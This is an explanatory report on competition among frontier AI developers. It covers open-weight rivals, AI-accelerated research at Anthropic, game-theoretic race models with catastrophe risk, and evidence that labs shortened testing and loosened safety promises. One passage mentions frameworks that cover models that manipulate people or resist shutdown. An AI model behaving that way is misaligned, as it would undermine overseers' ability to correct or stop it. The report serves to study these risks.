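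Paris-based Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, 2026). The model's size is weak evidence of its ability, but the release gives buyers a large open model from outside the United States and China.

Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks, compared with 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

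Suppose Claude costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents. A company could try Ergo first and send Claude the 35 per cent of tasks that Ergo fails. The average cost would be about 45 cents a task, and the two models together would complete at least as many tasks as Claude alone. This works only if the company can spot failures cheaply, for instance by running automatic tests on code. If it can, a clearly weaker model can still cost the leader more than half of its revenue.

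Amazon also has ample compute. As a cloud company, it can profit from giving a model away if customers rent its chips to run the model. If more hyperscalers did the same, open models would no longer depend on developers with small budgets.

### What keeps the leaders ahead?

Research costs the same however many customers a model has, so a large developer can spread the cost more thinly. Its average cost per million tokens is

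average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

where *F* is the yearly cost of research, *q* is the number of tokens sold, in millions, and *c* is the cost of running the model. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion a year on research and sells 10,000 trillion tokens. Research then adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens. A competitor that spends as much but sells a tenth of the volume has to add $10. If copying lets the competitor do its research for a tenth of the price, however, it also adds only $1, and the leader's advantage disappears.

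Companies that only host open models avoid most of this research cost. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. The comparison makes Fireworks look larger relative to OpenAI than it was, because OpenAI's figure is months older and excludes ChatGPT.

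Higher revenue also buys more compute, which helps build a better model, which brings in more revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate earlier in 2026. Growth had slowed by the third quarter but was still fast enough to pay for a lot of new chips. In 2025, Anthropic already spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

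Private usage data may also help. The developer of a coding agent can see which suggestions customers keep and where the agent gets stuck, although business contracts often forbid training on customers' data. Developers of open models see little of what happens on other people's machines, but Luong argues that they have their own feedback loop, in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. Companies rarely publish what they gain from either kind of feedback, so its value is hard to estimate.

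A leader can also keep its strongest model for its own staff or selected customers. Competitors then can't distil the model's answers, and the leader's researchers have a better tool than anyone else's. But the leader earns less from the model while it is new and most valuable. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, Claude Fable 5 reached the public 114 days later.

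With a release delay of about four months, an open model that is six months behind the best public model is about ten months behind the best model in existence. The gap between the developers is smaller, because makers of open models also have unreleased work.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to write research code, run experiments and monitor training. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much difference this makes. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

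METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

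The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It could also be because Anthropic trains its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

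Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's main conclusion partly on trust. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it thinks competitors could use its methods if they knew them.

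Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

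When OpenAI's researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them in October, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

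These percentages cover only work that researchers delegated, so they don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. They could also understate the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as agents get better. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than a junior researcher's salary, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. A small developer can rent many of the same models but would struggle to afford that much AI use for every researcher. AI-assisted research could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if their shares of the world's compute stay the same.

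### When a constant lag hides a growing gap

If a follower reaches every level of capability *L* months after the leader, the gap between them at time *t* is

gap = *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*)

where *C* is the leader's score. The gap is simply what the leader has gained in the last *L* months, so it grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when progress slows down.

Suppose the leader has been gaining 1 point a month and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is 6 points. Depending on the leader's pace from now on, the two could be in any of these positions a year later.

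| Leader's new pace | Follower's progress | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | Keeps the same lag | 6 points | 6 months |
| 2 points a month | Keeps the same lag | 12 points | 6 months |
| Half a point a month | Keeps the same lag | 3 points | 6 months |
| 2 points a month | Still gains 1 point a month | 18 points | 9 months |

In the last case, the gap triples while the lag grows by only half. So if open models go from six months behind to nine, the leader's advantage in capability could have grown greatly.

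Progress is also uneven, so a model can be only a few months behind and still score well below the leader. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

### Commodity or runaway lead?

A commodity is a product, such as wheat, that buyers choose by price because they don't much care who made it. Models could become commodities because most work needs only a certain level of skill. Once several models can summarise a lease properly, a law firm has little reason to pay extra for the best one. With a lag of about six months, anything the leaders can do now will soon be available from many suppliers at close to the cost of running the model. The leaders could then charge a premium only for their newest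 capabilities, and only for a short time.

So far, customers have not treated models as interchangeable. OpenAI and Anthropic still collect most of the revenue, and SemiAnalysis staff kept paying for Fable after an open model beat it on their own tests. Better models also create demand for work that older ones could not do reliably, such as long programming jobs. A developer whose new models keep making such work possible can earn a good income even while its older models become nearly worthless.

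The case for a runaway lead is that better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the public version.

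Faster progress would put one developer far ahead only if its discoveries stayed private or competitors lacked the compute to use them. The history of reasoning models suggests that neither condition can be assumed. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, and competitors copied them within months. OpenAI's agents are also improving, so the most likely near-term result of AI-assisted research may be two or three leaders who pull away from everyone else while still competing with each other.

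The most useful evidence on whether AI-assisted research is extending the leaders' advantage would be the followers' lag in months on private tests, measured the same way every quarter. A growing gap in points would not be enough, because the gap would also grow if leaders and followers both progressed faster. If the lag rose from six months to nine and then to twelve while the ratio of leaders' to followers' compute stayed the same, AI-assisted research would be the most likely cause.

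An assessment like METR's at Moonshot or Z.ai would also help, since a similar speed-up there would mean that the benefits are spreading. A shrinking price premium for the best model over one six months older would support the commodity argument, unless the leaders have stopped selling their best models.

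## Why would AI developers race, and why might racing make them less careful?

Developers have a reason to race when being first earns much more than being second, and a reason to be careless when care takes time and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Both conditions could hold for frontier AI. Competitors can often copy a new model within about half a year, but the revenue earned in the meantime helps pay for the next one. A serious accident could also hurt many people who never bought the product.

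Economists and AI researchers have built several formal models of such a race. Nobody can check the models against a real catastrophe, so they are mainly useful for finding out which assumptions lead to a dangerous race.

### How a close rival limits the leader's caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

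Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have a high *e* without disliking its rivals if it expects the winner to take the whole market.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can finish first only with a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore prefers to stay behind when

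(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader sets its safety level at *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the gap between it and the runner-up and *e* is the level of enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and the highest enmity, 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The runner-up never wins in this version of the model, but the leader takes risks to stay ahead of it.

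Knowing more about each other generally makes the teams more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. When that maximum is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
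| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close has a strong reason to skip safety precautions, while a team that knows nothing about any team's capability gains only a little, on average, from each precaution it skips. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

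Adding teams usually raises the risk as well. It can lower the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

Developers could also lower enmity by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a plan in which developers promise in advance to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes winning less attractive relative to losing. For example, if enmity is 1 and developers regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, pledging half of the windfall lowers the effective enmity to about 0.63. A leader with a gap of 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32.

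If competitors pledge to give away the whole prize, none of them has a reason to be less careful. In the two-team example with full information, each team's expected payoff then rises from 0.29 to 0.6, because giving the prize away reduces the payoff less than a 42 per cent chance of disaster does. But the promise has to bind every competitor, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce it in court.

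### Short races and long ones

Competition doesn't always reward carelessness. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones, but lose everything with probability *p*.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, they would do better to be safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

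If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful out of self-interest. Between the two thresholds, they would all be better off being careful but are careless anyway, so a common rule would help them. Below 33 per cent, they gain as a group from taking the risk, so a rule would cost them money. The lower range is a weak argument against regulation because the calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses.

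Developers who start out safe and then copy a rival's last move do not change these thresholds. In a long race, though, income from each round matters more than a distant prize, and safe strategies do much better. AI development resembles the long race if models become commodities and nobody ever wins outright. But if developers believe that AI-assisted research will soon give somebody a permanent lead, they may cut corners as they would in a short race, even if that belief is wrong.

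### A prize for one, a catastrophe for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition might shorten the most dangerous stage of AI development. This "takeoff period" begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper models three developers, who each decide what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. The faster they go, the less time they have to learn how to make the next AI safe.

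One developer eventually wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a developer's odds. In the baseline, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 per cent of the time rather than a third. But a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the damage its speed adds.

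Suppose a developer is considering one more month of delay. Getting its money later reduces its payoff by 0.25 per cent, and the worse odds of winning the prize reduce it by about another 2.5 per cent. Since the developer bears only a third of the damage, it delays only if the month cuts the hazard by three times the total of 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. (Hazard here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of danger, which is larger than the probability of catastrophe.) Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, nobody's odds change and all the damage counts, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 per cent.

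In Gan's model, racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that share. The model therefore can't be used to work out how dangerous AI is, only to estimate how much difference a common rule would make if the scenario were right.

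The results depend a good deal on the assumed danger.

| | 75% chance when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Length of takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Hazard cut needed before a racing developer accepts a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
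| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The 48 months is not a figure that Gan reports, but it follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.

The contest's share of the gap depends on whether it is removed first or second, because the contest and the shared hazard multiply each other. In the 75 per cent scenario, removing the contest alone reduces the risk to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule's 6 per cent. If each developer first had to bear all the damage its own speed adds, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest would then close only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. In the 25 per cent scenario, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

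Impatience and the damage that falls on others are enough to make developers race this fast if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent. Gan reports median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, but expects the risk to be higher if a fast takeoff happens.

The 69 months is neither a forecast nor a recommendation. Under the common rule, developers would use only 0.06 per cent of their compute for capability research, and they would finish within six years only because their compute doubled every six months, growing roughly 2,900-fold in total. That is a fourfold increase each year, whereas the computing power sold worldwide has recently been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would be 47 per cent. The rule also maximises the developers' joint profit, so it leaves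 out customers' losses from a delay and the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else.

Slowing down helps in this model because people learn about safety as time passes. If they learned nothing, each extra month would prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. Someone who doubts that safety research makes steady progress should also doubt the case for delay.

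### What one careful developer can achieve

If one of the three developers slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of this reduction comes from the first developer's own slowdown. Each developer contributes a third of the hazard at a given pace, so the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had kept their research share at 50 per cent.

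Rivals could also respond in the opposite direction. For small changes in pace, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what developers keep anyway, because better odds leave them less to gain from extra speed. They speed up if the prize is small. Gan's baseline happens to lie exactly between the two cases.

Requiring every developer to do more safety work has a similar limitation. When all three spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, they raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because speed has become less dangerous. The risk still falls, but only to 54 per cent, whereas it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not pace, would not slow the race in this model.

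With two developers instead of three, takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 per cent. With four or five, takeoff lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent. These figures assume that adding a developer does not make development more dangerous at a given pace. If each new developer brings its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

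### How people play the game

The models assume that developers calculate their best strategy, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them. Each participant ran a company in a technology race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

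If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the player who was ahead received 100 units, worth £2, or both received 50 if they were level. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

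Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent. Always choosing Unsafe was therefore slightly better for both players in the low-risk group and much worse in the other groups. Even in those other groups, a player could gain a lot by choosing Unsafe occasionally. A player who did so once in nine rounds against an always-Safe rival would win outright and, even with the 90 per cent maximum, had only a 10 per cent chance of losing the money.

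The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a barely statistically significant difference.

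The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were roughly 80 to 140 per cent higher after a rival had done so, depending on the statistical model. Participants whose first choice was Unsafe also chose it more often later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the further ahead a player was, the less likely they were to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. These are correlations found after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

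Only the player who caused a setback suffered from it, so the experiment tests the effect of a prize but not of a shared catastrophe. People playing for a few pounds also may not behave like executives with billions of dollars and a board of directors. Still, the experiment suggests that raising the penalty may do little when people are watching a competitor. The tendency to follow a rival could also make people more careful, if the rival starts out careful.

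### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game in pairs. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 per cent.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
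| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Most of the models played more uniformly than people did. When the researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, human players appeared in all of them, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as humans, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. Claude Opus 5 responded strongly to the stated risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, whereas people played much the same at 60 per cent as at 90.

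In the models that the researchers tested with a range of personalities, changing the instructions from describing a very cautious personality to a very risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In races with three to five players, the effect of being behind varied by model. Without a personality description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time in any position.

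It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. The stronger models might have done much better. Even so, the results are more informative about how a company might instruct an AI agent that makes competitive decisions for it than about any fixed attitude the models have towards risk.

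### Does caution have to cost speed?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Some safety work involves a smaller tradeoff because customers want it. A bank that buys a coding agent, for example, will pay more for one that doesn't delete its records. If each unit of safety reduces capability by only half a unit, the leader can be twice as safe, and a gap of 0.2 with the highest enmity gives a safety level of 0.4 rather than 0.2. If safety work improves the product enough to offset the lost capability, the leader can be fully safe.

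*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses what normally makes companies careful. Customers pay less for dangerous products, accidents damage a company's reputation, injured people can sue, and regulators can impose fines. These pressures help explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not generally compete by skipping safety tests.

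All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time, but they argue that the pressures that push companies to make other products safe are probably weaker for AI. Buyers find it hard to judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Many of the people who could be harmed are not customers. A company's reputation suffers only after a failure, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

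Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent very large accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's owners can expect to lose only $10 billion. Competition should therefore do the least harm to the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as reliability, and the most to protection against rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders.

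Being first may also be less valuable than it is in the models. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and get a better idea of what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues cite studies which conclude that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. In AI, though, the leaders still collect most of the revenue even when others copy them, and a lead that lasts only months gives a developer more reason to hurry with the next model than a long lead would.

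### How competitors could slow down together

Whether a company should be careful depends partly on whether it expects its rivals to be. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is careful. Askell and colleagues write that a company will choose care when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it rushes, and *d* if both rush. Cooperation becomes more likely as trust (*p*) rises, as *a* and *b* rise, and as *c* and *d* fall.

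Suppose a company earns 3 if both it and its rival are careful (*a*), 0 if only it is careful (*b*), 4 if only it rushes (*c*) and 1 if both rush (*d*). It then earns 1 more by rushing whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful gives it no reason to be careful too. If competitors can copy so quickly that rushing alone earns only 2, the company does better by being careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If a careful company that gets overtaken also still earns 0.5, that threshold falls to a third. A rule or agreement therefore doesn't have to create complete trust, as long as it reduces what a company gains by rushing alone and what its careful rival loses.

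Industries have tried to regulate themselves before. American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. Self-regulation is also easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect the others to retaliate. That threat is much weaker if one company expects to win the race permanently.

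An agreement on pace would also need monitoring, since a company that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that knowing a rival's position is dangerous when nothing restrains the teams, so the argument that ignorance makes racers safer does not apply under an agreement. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan summarises, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Companies would also have to satisfy competition law, and would probably find it easier to defend a joint safety standard than an agreement on prices or output.

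Developers might slow down without any agreement on speed if they all immediately published whatever they learned about making models more capable. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also advance all the others equally, so it would bring the payoff and the danger closer for everyone in the same proportion. In Gan's model, developers then slow down out of self-interest to the same pace as under a common rule.

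In practice, publication is rarely that complete. If developers published their findings six months late, a discovery would still give its owner a six-month head start, which multiplies the owner's odds against each rival by about 1.6 in the model's baseline. Developers would also be tempted to keep their best results private. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published findings without publishing their own.

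Releasing a model's weights isn't enough either, because the weights don't necessarily show others how to build a better model. This partial openness helps followers stay close to the leader, and in the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes less care when a follower is close.

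## Has competition in fact sped up releases and weakened caution?

Competition has almost certainly brought some release dates forward. OpenAI has also added an exception to its safety policy for cases where rivals are careless, and Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its best-known safety promise. It is harder to show that the models became more dangerous as a result. In September 2026, although competition had not eased, OpenAI shelved a new model because it had done badly in safety tests.

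### What to look for

If competition makes developers less careful, we would expect new models to come out closer together and developers to spend less time testing them. We would also expect companies to loosen their safety promises and cite competition from rivals as the reason, and some accidents to result from haste.

Shorter gaps between releases and shorter tests can also have harmless causes. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. A company that works twice as fast can release twice as often without taking less care. Automated tests also finish sooner than manual ones. Suppose a developer used to release two models a year and test each for 60 days. If it now releases eight smaller updates and tests each for 15 days, it still does 120 days of testing a year. Fifteen days may be enough for a small update,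 but testers will miss any problem that takes a month to find.

Company insiders' stated reasons are therefore better evidence than release dates, although insiders can also use a rival as a convenient excuse.

### Release dates

| Product line | Release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main GPT models | GPT-5 (7 August 2025), 5.1 (12 November), 5.2 (11 December), 5.4 (5 March 2026), 5.5 (23 April) | 97, 29, 84, 49 |
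| Anthropic's Opus models | Opus 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 August), 4.5 (24 November), 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 75, 111, 73 |
| Google's Gemini Pro models | 2.5 (25 March 2025), 3 (18 November), 3.1 (19 February 2026) | 238, 93 |

OpenAI had taken 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Anthropic nearly 15 months to get from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4. That comparison exaggerates the change, because companies choose their own version numbers and both released other strong models in between. The gaps within the table show no steady trend, except perhaps at Google, which has only two gaps.

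The release dates suggest that companies watch each other. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro, and it released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In March a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, said that one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark every week and called this "a blessing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But a company can time an announcement to draw attention from a competitor's without testing the model any less.

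GPT-5.2 is a clearer case. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's model. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in the works for months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Even if the Journal was right, the employees apparently wanted time to make the product better, which doesn't necessarily mean safer.

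Google has been more open about its motive. In spring 2025 Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry.

### How long do developers test?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources, eight people who knew the company's testing process, blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

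Some outside testers had longer. METR had about three weeks with o3, which it considered short. The six months for GPT-4 may be an unfair comparison, because OpenAI had never released a model like it and had little idea what to look for. Still, this is the best evidence that competition has reduced testing, since the people involved described the cut and the reason for it.

Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Outsiders could not check the companies' safety tests before people started using the models, though neither case proves that the company skipped them.

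In 2026 the trend partly reversed. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary review in which developers give federal agencies a new model 30 days before its public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is several times longer than some testers had with o3, though far short of six months. Anthropic has gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares these evaluators to supervisors who sit among a bank's own staff, and he wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

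### Safety promises with exceptions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the protections each one requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase that danger. It would also have to announce the adjustment and stay more careful than the other developer.

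The last condition keeps two companies that both follow this policy from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, because neither could justify being less careful than the other. But a third company without such a policy could lower the standard for both, because they could take few precautions and still be slightly more careful than a reckless competitor.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped the promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures for them. The 2024 version had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, according to Time, Anthropic will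 delay development only if it considers itself the leader of the race and the risk of catastrophe significant.

This is the clearest example of a company loosening a safety promise because of its rivals. Anthropic had other reasons too, including slow progress on government rules and the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities. In the same revision, it gave up a promise that might have made it lose the race and committed to regular public reports on its models' risks, which it could publish while still competing.

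Google acknowledged the same problem in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, where it described the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. That September, Google extended the framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down, which is evidence against a general retreat from caution.

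California law now makes such changes easier to see. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They can still weaken a promise, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking one that is in force.

### An accident blamed on haste

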